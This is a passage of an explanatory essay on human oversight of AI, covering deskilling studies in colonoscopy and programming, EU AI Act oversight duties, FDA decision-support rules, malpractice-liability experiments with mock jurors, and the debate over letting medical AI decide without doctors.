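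The five women among the 19 doctors account for most of the fall. Their rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the men's dropped from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, which could be chance. Doctors with unusually high rates in one short period tend to have lower rates in the next, with or without AI. The drop is large enough to take seriously, but the study had no comparison centres that did not use AI, so it can't show that AI caused the drop.

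### Norwegian endoscopists after the AI was gone

A newer trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

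| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did detectably better or worse afterwards than before. But the trial could have missed a real loss, because the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

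Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The decline may be temporary. If so, it looks more like a lapse of attention than a lost skill, since a doctor who is used to seeing marks on the screen may search less actively when there are none. Another possibility is that stopping had little effect on the experienced Norwegians because they had never relied much on the AI, which didn't improve their detection rate.

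Other colonoscopy research is mildly reassuring. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* cites as encouraging a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, although doctors may also have improved over that time for other reasons. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it, but there were only six of them.

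The Polish and Norwegian studies measured how well doctors perform without AI, which is not quite the skill they need to override it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software marks 90 of 100 polyps and a doctor working alone finds 70. If the doctor also finds 70 percent of the polyps the software misses, together they miss 3. If the doctor's unaided rate falls by a fifth, to 56 percent, together they miss between 4 and 5, but the doctor alone misses 44 instead of 30, so the lost skill matters most when the software is off. The combined figures are optimistic if the doctor and the software tend to miss the same flat, pale polyps, and they would not hold if the doctor stopped looking anywhere without a mark.

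### What programmers trust AI with

Programmers have taken up AI faster than doctors have. Stack Overflow (2025), a question-and-answer site for programmers, reported that 80 percent of the developers it surveyed that year used AI tools, but only 29 percent trusted their accuracy, down from 40 percent in earlier years. According to ADTmag (2026), developers complained of output that looks plausible and compiles but still wastes their time.

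Use has become more frequent since then. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73 percent of those who use coding assistants or agents do so daily. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), about 14,300 people gave these answers when asked how much they trust the output.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
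| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the favourable answers and reports that 87 percent of respondents had some trust in AI in 2026, up from 31 percent in 2025. Most of that increase probably comes from a change in the question, which was about accuracy in 2025. The 87 percent includes people who trust AI only with low-risk tasks. Our World in Data also warns in *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) that respondents choose to take part, so they may not represent developers in general.

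The most popular answer is to trust AI where you can verify its output. This is a sensible policy, but its safety depends on how well you can verify. Developers seem to follow something like it. Among those who use AI, 67 percent use it to generate code in areas they know well, and only 20 percent use it to deploy, run or repair live systems.

Developers have misjudged how AI affects their speed before. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. The AI tools they used are now long out of date. The developers took 19 percent longer on tasks where they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. (Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract.)

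The slowdown has not lasted. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that 10 of the original developers took 18 percent less time with AI, and that 47 new ones took 4 percent less. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable and probably too low. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR's trials measured speed, not how well developers review code, so they don't show whether developers would notice getting worse at catching errors.

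### Learning a library with and without help

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI keeps programmers from learning what they would need to check its work. In research done at Anthropic, they randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant. Everyone had 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. The assistant, based on GPT-4o, could write the complete solution if asked. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

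The AI group averaged about 50 percent on the quiz and the other group about 65 percent. (Anthropic gives 67 percent in its summary, but its chart and the 4.15-point gap on a 27-point quiz fit 65 percent better.) The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be chance. The score gap was widest on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

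They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| Style of use | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
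| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The seven people who asked the AI only about concepts scored as well as the group without AI, and took no longer. This doesn't show that anyone could avoid the loss by using AI this way, because participants chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have been stronger or more curious programmers to begin with. The 86 percent figure is also weak evidence because it comes from two people.

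Participants took the quiz within minutes of the tasks, so it can't show how long the gap lasts. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a follow-up with 55 participants after 48 hours. Of those who had used AI, 41 percent couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4 percent of those who hadn't.

AI assistance doesn't always reduce later unaided performance. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked for explanations gained the most. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among those who had asked for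 solutions instead of hints. This matches the pattern Shen and Tamkin found, but here too people chose what to ask.

All of this evidence concerns skills that people were still learning. Programmers with twenty years of practice might keep their debugging skills for a long time, as the experienced Norwegian doctors seem to have kept theirs. But new libraries appear constantly, so even experienced programmers have to keep learning to check code that uses them.

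### Fast tests and slow reviewers

An endoscopist who overlooks an adenoma may never find out, or may find out years later when the patient has cancer, but a programmer can run a test and see within seconds that the code fails. Similar feedback helped Jones's students stop believing an unreliable assistant. Tests also catch many mistakes even when nobody is looking for them.

Software tests find only the problems that somebody thought to test for. They may show that a payment goes through without showing that a stranger can read the card number. Developers increasingly have AI write the tests too, and a model that is wrong about what the program should do may write a test with the same mistake. Somebody therefore still has to read the code. Daws (2026), in *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually*, reports that manual checks still determine what reaches live systems.

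Code review is becoming the bottleneck in software development. In one analysis of more than 10,000 developers, teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more code changes and spent 91 percent more time on review, but their delivery of finished software did not improve.

When a team produces more code, more errors can get past its reviewers even if the code is as good as before. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a week, one in ten has a serious bug that the tests miss, and reviewers have 50 hours. They spend half an hour on each change and catch 60 percent of the bugs, so 4 get through. With AI, the team makes 200 changes a week. Reviewers now have 15 minutes for each and catch, say, 40 percent of the bugs, so 12 of the 20 get through. To bring that number back to 4, the AI would have to write code with a third as many bugs per change.

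The catch rates in that example matter most, but they are invented. The surveys show that developers review AI-written code, and the analysis of teams shows that review takes longer, but neither measured how many errors reviewers find. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions come closer to measuring this, and the results suggest that people who let AI do the work would find fewer errors.

### Ways to keep the skill

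Experts quoted by The Decoder after the Polish study called for performance monitoring, training and regular practice without AI. Doctors at the Polish centres already had such practice, in effect, because they did 47 percent of their colonoscopies with the software off, but their detection rate still fell. Since no centre used AI every day, the study can't show whether the AI-free days prevented a larger fall. The Norwegian results suggest that a break of some months might help more than alternating days with and without AI, but neither study compared the two.

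Practice without AI can also reduce the number of patients in whom doctors find polyps. Based on the Norwegian figures, inexperienced doctors performing 100 colonoscopies without AI would find a sizeable polyp in about 8 fewer patients than they would with it. Experienced doctors showed no detectable drop, so practice without AI reduces detection least among doctors who already have the skill.

Experts may not follow instructions to work without AI. Developers in METR's study avoided tasks they might have to do without it, even when METR paid them $50 an hour. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, about a quarter to a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

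A hospital could notice a fall in the detection rate from 28.4 to 22.4 percent across its whole staff, but it would seldom know which doctors needed help. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing the same fall in one doctor, it would need records of roughly 800 unaided colonoscopies before AI was introduced and another 800 afterward. The Polish doctors averaged about 40 in each period.

Known test cases, like the old mammograms in Evans's study, could give a quicker answer. A software company could mix faulty code into its reviewers' normal work if it removed the fault before release. Endoscopists would have to watch recordings, since nobody can plant a polyp in a patient, and they may search recordings differently. Evans and colleagues didn't test whether the planted cases kept the radiologists alert, but telling reviewers afterwards what they had missed would at least give them feedback.

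Early attempts to train people on a system's failures have had poor results. The debugging exercise in He et al. left crowdworkers slightly less accurate, and the AI course in Qazi's trial did not stop doctors from accepting planted errors. Neither was meant to maintain the underlying skill. Interfaces that make experts answer before seeing the AI's answer would give them some unaided practice on every case, but experiments on these interfaces measured accuracy on the day, not months later.

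Employers probably have to test people without AI to find out who can still do the job alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, found that people's performance with AI overstated how well they did once it was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and linked them to supervised, in-person contests that ban AI. The patterns suggest that the qualifying rounds admitted people who had used AI to support their practice and screened out those who had used it to replace practice, although both groups can produce the same work with AI.

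## The legal duty to oversee and the legal risk of overriding

Whether experts can still catch a system's errors will soon be a legal question in Europe. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, meaning that a person must be able to monitor, question, reject or stop them. High-risk systems include many used in policing, immigration and the courts, and AI in medical devices often qualifies too. But liability law determines who pays when an expert's decision harms someone, and a doctor who was entitled to reject an AI's advice may do worse in court for having done so.

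### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, sets out the oversight duty. Providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or both.

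The article then lists five things that the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to do. One is to understand its relevant capacities and limitations and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning. An overall accuracy figure might satisfy a lenient reading of this clause, but it wouldn't tell a doctor which patients the system gets wrong.

They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly with systems that give people recommendations. Awareness alone seems to achieve little, judging by Peters and Scharlau's sceptical instruction and the AI course in Qazi's trial. The clause does not mention the opposite mistake, automation neglect.

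Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. For a radiologist, this should include knowing how much of a prediction rests on evidence they have already seen, which the radiologists in Agarwal's study failed to account for.

Fourth, overseers must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This right belongs to whoever is assigned to oversee the system, who may not be the person at the bedside. Melissa Beebe, the nurse who had to follow a sepsis alert unless a physician approved an override, might not have this right under such a law, because her hospital could argue that the physician was the overseer.

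Finally, overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. This matters most for machines that act by themselves, since an expert can ignore a recommendation. But a hospital may still need to switch off a diagnostic tool for everyone, for example if its accuracy falls.

Overseers must be able to do all five, "as appropriate and proportionate", but the list doesn't require them to do any of them well. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how to check compliance. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that the manual describes the system's limits and that the override button works. Testing whether the oversight is effective would require something closer to a planted-error experiment on the people who will do the job.

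Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. *EduPanel*'s checkers had a very different task, but their rates (44 percent of errors caught, 10 percent of correct assessments wrongly rejected) give some idea of what a second checker adds. If two such people check independently and either can block a match, together they catch

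1 − (1 − 0.44)² = 69 percent

of the errors and wrongly block 19 percent of the correct matches. That is probably a good trade when a false match could lead to an arrest. The gain shrinks if the second checker knows that the first has already said yes, so the word "separately" matters. Unfortunately, the rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and these are the areas where a false match can do the most harm.

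High-risk systems don't have to meet any of these requirements yet. The duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include those for policing and migration. For AI that is high-risk because it falls under EU product-safety law, which is how medical devices usually qualify, the date is August 2, 2028, according to the EU Council announcement reported in Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission's updated text marks no changes to Article 14.

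### An American exemption for advice that clinicians can review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law excludes some decision-support software from that definition, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the FDA interprets the exclusion. The FDA issued the current version on January 29, 2026, replacing one issued three weeks earlier.

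According to the CITI Program, a training provider, software must meet four criteria to avoid regulation as a medical device. It must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or guidelines, and support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

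Before the January revision, exempt software had to offer a list of options. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the FDA now won't enforce its device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

The agency also changed how it treats urgent decisions. Under its 2022 guidance, software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion, which covers supporting a professional's decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that urgency now counts under the fourth criterion, because a clinician in a hurry may not be able to review anything. The National Law Review adds that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is. The fourth criterion seems a more sensible place for the rule, but the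 FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical", and a sepsis alert could well fail that criterion.

The EU and the US therefore use human review for nearly opposite purposes. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow human oversight in addition to meeting requirements on accuracy, data and record-keeping. Under the American exemption, software avoids the FDA's device requirements partly because clinicians can review its advice. If they don't actually review it, the American approach has fewer other safeguards.

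The best-known evidence on whether they do is only partly relevant. In Jabbour's study, heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from biased models, but those models analyzed X-rays, which would rule out the exemption anyway. An exempt program might instead show the guideline and lab results behind its advice, which are much easier to check than a heatmap. But written reasons didn't clearly solve the problem in Spitzer's trial.

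### When oversight makes a flawed system acceptable

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that oversight rules can do harm even when everyone obeys them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them, because a human reviewer makes an agency feel safe adopting a tool it might otherwise have rejected. When the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

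Suppose an agency will accept errors in at most 5 percent of cases, and a tool errs in 15 percent. The vendor promises a human reviewer who will catch two-thirds of the errors, which would bring the rate down to 5 percent, so the agency buys the tool. If the reviewer catches only one error in five, the error rate is 12 percent, plus any correct decisions the reviewer wrongly overrides. Without the promise of oversight, the agency would have rejected the tool and been better protected.

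In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court gave human discretion this role. It allowed judges to consider a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial tool, when sentencing, but the score could not determine the sentence, and judges had to receive written warnings about the tool's limitations. The warnings were a weak safeguard, since general warnings have achieved little in experiments. Practitioners have similar worries about the AI Act. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one practitioner complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

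Some people do oversee algorithms well, including the child-welfare staff with the faulty software and the best of Angelova's judges, so Green's first claim is too strong if it means that nobody does. But an agency can't assume that its own staff will do as well. Green would require the agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that there is evidence for the kind of oversight it proposes. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

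Such a rule would make planted-error tests much more common. It could also block useful tools, since the experiments are slow and a good system makes few errors to test people on. Green's argument is about governments, which can force people to accept their decisions, so requiring public approval for every hospital's diagnostic software would be harder to justify.

### Distrust as a rule for institutions

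Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, starts from the same evidence that people oversee AI badly, but wants to redesign oversight to account for it. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) argues that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and that the AI Act gives little guidance on how to make oversight effective. Constitutions have to work even when officials are incompetent or self-interested, so Laux borrows six principles from them. Those in charge should have to justify their decisions, serve for limited terms, decide collectively, have limited powers, answer to courts and work transparently.

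Peters and Visser want users to feel some distrust towards the system. Laux's principles apply that distrust to the human overseers as well, and they can work even if nobody feels suspicious. For example, a hospital could have a separate team insert known errors into the radiologists' work, rotate the people who check the results, and hold both the radiologists and the software company accountable for them. These safeguards wouldn't depend on radiologists remembering automation bias at the end of a long shift.

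Laux also distinguishes between overseers who take part in making a decision and those who correct it afterwards. A judge setting bail is the first kind, since a bail order can't be made without a judge. A supervisor who audits a month of bail orders is the second. Both need good information and reasons to use it well, but the supervisor also needs independence from the people who made the decisions. Article 14 lists the same abilities for both kinds of overseer.

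More checking helps only if the people doing it have better incentives. US immigration officers had supervisors to check their decisions, but those supervisors pushed them towards the tool. Laux's demand that overseers answer to courts might have helped. But there is little direct evidence on how well the full set of checks would work, and it would take up a lot of highly paid people's time. Green's demand for evidence should apply to these checks too.

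### How mock jurors judge an override

Doctors may be reluctant to override AI because of the courts, even though courts are supposed to give experts good incentives. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested this with mock jurors in a study published in NEJM AI in 2025. They recruited 1,334 American adults and described cases in which a patient or family had sued a radiologist, one over missed bleeding in the brain and the other over a missed lung cancer. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, participants answered one question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" Answering "no" meant siding with the plaintiff.

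The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of a case. The versions differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate. The brain bleed figures below come from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), except for the last row, which comes from Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026).

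| What participants read | Sided with the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| The AI also missed the bleed, and they learned its error rate | about 33% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The radiologist used no AI | just over 56% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

The radiologist looked much worse when the AI had flagged the bleed. When the AI had also missed it, that may have helped the radiologist slightly, though the 6-point difference could be chance. In the lung cancer case, 78.7 percent sided with the plaintiff when the AI had flagged the cancer, again more than when the AI had missed it too.

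Some of this may be reasonable. A flag is evidence that should make a radiologist look again, so missing a flagged bleed can be worse than missing an unflagged one. But jurors hear only about a flag that turned out to be right. Most flags from a noisy system are false, and a doctor who correctly dismisses those will never be sued over them.

Error rates can give jurors some of that missing context. When an AI flags something, the relevant figure is the false discovery rate, the share of its flags that are wrong. When it finds nothing, the relevant figure is the false omission rate, the share of its "clear" scans that contain the abnormality. In the brain-bleed case, telling participants the false omission rate reduced support for the plaintiff from a half to a third.

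Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think of AI as magic, and have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it once they learn that it makes mistakes. This is plausible for the cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed, but they agreed in the comparison where the figure fell from a half to a third. Perhaps jurors learned from the error rate that even good software sometimes misses a bleed, and so found the radiologist's miss more forgivable.

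### Rejecting advice that matches normal care

Other experiments have dealt with treatment. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer surveyed Americans in March 2020 about a doctor who had received a chemotherapy recommendation from an AI. Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because that law tends to protect doctors who provide standard care.

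*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so the researchers included German physicians as well as members of the public. In every version, a woman with ovarian cancer was harmed after treatment. The AI had recommended either the standard dose of a drug or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had either accepted the advice or given the other dose. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

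| AI's advice and doctor's decision | Dose given | US public (1,202) | German physicians (248) | German public (1,358) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard, rejected | Nonstandard | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. When the advice was nonstandard, they rated accepting and rejecting it as similarly reasonable. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that liability law doesn't necessarily discourage the use of AI, and that doctors have a strong incentive to follow advice that matches standard care.

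A doctor who rejects standard advice departs from both the AI and normal practice, so the comparison between accepting and rejecting it can't show how much the AI mattered. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the two. Among those who gave the nonstandard dose, the AI's support raised the rating by about 0.4 points with the American public and by nearly 0.8 with German physicians. It made no clear difference to the German public. So the AI's opinion did seem to carry weight of its own, most of all with the medical experts. (The physicians came from four academic hospitals, and court-appointed experts may be more specialised.)

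The finding that accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice are "equivalent" rests on a loose definition, which covers any difference smaller than half a standard deviation. For the American public, that is about 0.8 points, which is larger than the 0.71 points that separated accepting from rejecting standard advice. The American data do make a large difference unlikely, but for German physicians, accepting nonstandard advice could still have an advantage of up to about 0.7 points.

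In both sets of experiments, participants read a short description, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate together. Courts have decided few cases of this kind, so simulations are still the best evidence available.

### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein's group has since found a way to protect radiologists who disagree with AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about another brain-bleed case in which the AI correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist disagreed. The patient then received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. Half read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist had interpreted it first without the AI and then with it.

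After a single reading, 74.7 percent sided with the plaintiff, compared with 52.9 percent after a double reading. The second figure is close to the first study's rate for radiologists without AI, so reading the scan twice may remove most of the penalty. The study appeared in Nature Health in March 2026, according to Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

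The radiologist was equally wrong in both versions of the story, and the patient was equally harmed. Participants apparently gave credit for the extra care, or for forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because no group read about a radiologist who looked twice with the AI's result on screen both times. The difference matters for hospitals because recording a quick first impression takes much less time than a full second reading. Answering before seeing the AI's result might also protect against some wrong advice, as Buçinca's forcing designs did.

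### Who pays when the advice is wrong

In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' group, proposed changing the law to divide liability among physicians, developers and health systems. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the proposal also targets indemnification clauses, contract terms that decide who covers the cost of a claim.

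In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a product, the AMA wants the organisations that required or supplied it to be responsible for its harmful errors. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes one of the AMA's examples, in which an AI recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results that the physician can't check.

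An Alabama lawsuit over a patient's death shows why doctors are worried. The developer of software that screened for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Green warned about a similar situation, in which a policy rather than a contract puts the human in charge. Johns Hopkins researchers have found that people consistently hold physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, apparently because physicians seem to control how the technology is used.

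The AMA also wants physicians to stay in control, and in June 2026 it adopted policies under which AI should assist them and never decide on its own. It can consistently want both control and protection from liability for doctors, because a doctor may be able to reject advice but unable to see that its inputs are out of date. But if doctors are to be the safeguard against bad advice, a law that frees them from liability whenever they follow it would weaken one of their reasons to check it.

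The proposed shield may also fail to protect the doctors in Bernstein's experiments, because when a radiologist rejects a correct flag, the mistake is the radiologist's and the AI product hasn't injured anyone. Suppose the shield cut a radiologist's chance of losing the case from 50 percent to zero when the AI had made the same mistake, but left it at 73 percent when the radiologist had rejected a correct flag. The gap would grow from 23 points to 73, making agreement with the AI by far the safer choice. Lawmakers could avoid this by also protecting doctors who override a system for recorded and medically sound reasons. The performance data the AMA demands might also help, because it would give juries the error rates that made Bernstein's participants more lenient.

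### Free to override, but at a price

A right to override only means that nobody forbids it. A doctor with that right can still feel pressure to comply. When a miss does the patient nine times as much harm as a false alarm (*M* = 9 and *F* = 1), the doctor should already be more than 90 percent sure before overriding a "yes". Now let *L* be the legal cost that the doctor expects to bear personally after a miss. A doctor who counts it will override only above

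(*M* + *L*)/(*M* + *L* + *F*).

If *L* is 10, the threshold rises to 95 percent. Patients whose doctors are between 90 and 95 percent sure will have scans or treatment that, on balance, they would be better off without. Bernstein calls ordering such extra scans and exams defensive medicine.

Most of that pressure exists without any AI. In the brain-bleed case, a correct flag raised the chance of losing in court by about 30 percent, from 56 to 73 percent. If *L* rises by the same proportion, from 10 to 13, the threshold rises only from 95.0 to 95.7 percent. But in the experiments, the patient had already sued, and a recorded AI warning might also make a lawyer more willing to take the case. If the warning also doubled the chance of a lawsuit, *L* would be 26 and the threshold about 97 percent.

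Some radiologists report this pressure. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with an AI tool for detecting brain bleeds. Of these, 32.3 percent were concerned about their legal vulnerability when they overrode the tool, and only 20 percent thought it improved patients' care. Presumably, at least some of those who were concerned about overriding the tool did not think it improved care.

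Pressure to comply can help where experts override too often, as most of the judges in Angelova's study did. A recommendation can also counteract fear of blame, as Kentucky's did when it made lenient decisions safer for judges. But legal pressure applies to every flag, good or bad, much as a general warning applies to every recommendation, so it doesn't help the doctor tell which flags are false.

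Adam Hart refused to give the fluids even though the alert, the protocol and the charge nurse's order all called for them. If he had given them and the woman had died, he could have cited all three in his defence, but if she had died of sepsis after he refused, he could have cited only his own judgement and the catheter he had seen.

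## Proposals to let the system decide without the expert

The American Medical Association assumes in all its proposals on liability that a doctor makes the final decision. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, 2026), an essay in the medical journal JAMA, argues that this arrangement will soon make care worse in much of the mental work of medicine. This extends the case for high trust, because if doctors should almost always follow the system, a hospital may do better to let it decide without them.

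### The case for leaving the doctor out

Emanuel and colleagues argue that language models already match or beat doctors at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors lose skills. They also predict that AI alone will provide better care than doctors aided by AI. The physician Robert Wachter has predicted the opposite, with AI alone as medicine's "economy class".

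Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) draws much of its evidence from simulations, but it also cites a trial with real patients. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Insulin dosing is unusually well suited to a machine because blood-sugar readings soon show whether the last dose was right.

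The argument for letting the system decide alone gets stronger as systems improve. Suppose an expert is right on 75 percent of yes-or-no questions, and the system's errors are unrelated to the expert's. If the system is right 85 percent of the time, the expert is right in about 35 percent of their disagreements. If the system improves to 97 percent, that falls to about 8 percent. If the expert then overrode the system in a random half of their disagreements, accuracy would fall from 97 percent to 86 percent.

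Emanuel and colleagues give two reasons to expect bad overrides. One is algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. They report that about 75 percent of studies of this tendency have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. It is consistent with Angelova's study, in which most of the bail judges would have done better to override less. It fits less well with the doctors who accepted so many planted errors, though an expert who can't tell good advice from bad may well reject good advice and also accept bad advice.

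Their other reason is deskilling. They cite research on endoscopists, but the evidence from that field is mixed. The argument is also partly circular, because if AI erodes doctors' skills, using it more widely would keep strengthening the case for using it alone.

Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which offers online medical care, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The AMA, which represents doctors, has the opposite interest. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop".

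### When a person and an AI do worse than the AI alone

In the best-known example, published in 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 American physicians up to six written cases. The physicians who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those with only ordinary reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

Doctors don't always lose that much of the AI's advantage. In Everett's trial, which used the same cases, doctors came within 2 to 5 points of the AI alone. So the size of the loss seems to depend on how doctors and AI work together, and perhaps on how familiar the doctors are with AI.

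A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 106 experiments, most of them outside medicine. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. When people were more accurate than the AI, working with it improved their score by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, people working with it scored 0.54 standard deviations below the AI alone.

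In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent, and people using the AI 69 percent. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people using the AI 90 percent. Perhaps people who know a subject better than the AI are also better at judging when to ignore its advice.

This comparison is slightly unfair to teams. If a person and an AI are equally good, chance will put one ahead in any experiment, and the team is then compared with that inflated score. That could explain a small average loss, but probably not one of half a standard deviation. A bigger limitation is that the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved language models.

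The medical evidence supports a weaker claim than the essay makes. Medical Economics describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. This does not show that adding physicians made the results worse. If the two perform about equally, the doctor's check takes time but does no harm on average, and it may be worth having for the rare case where the AI makes a serious error.

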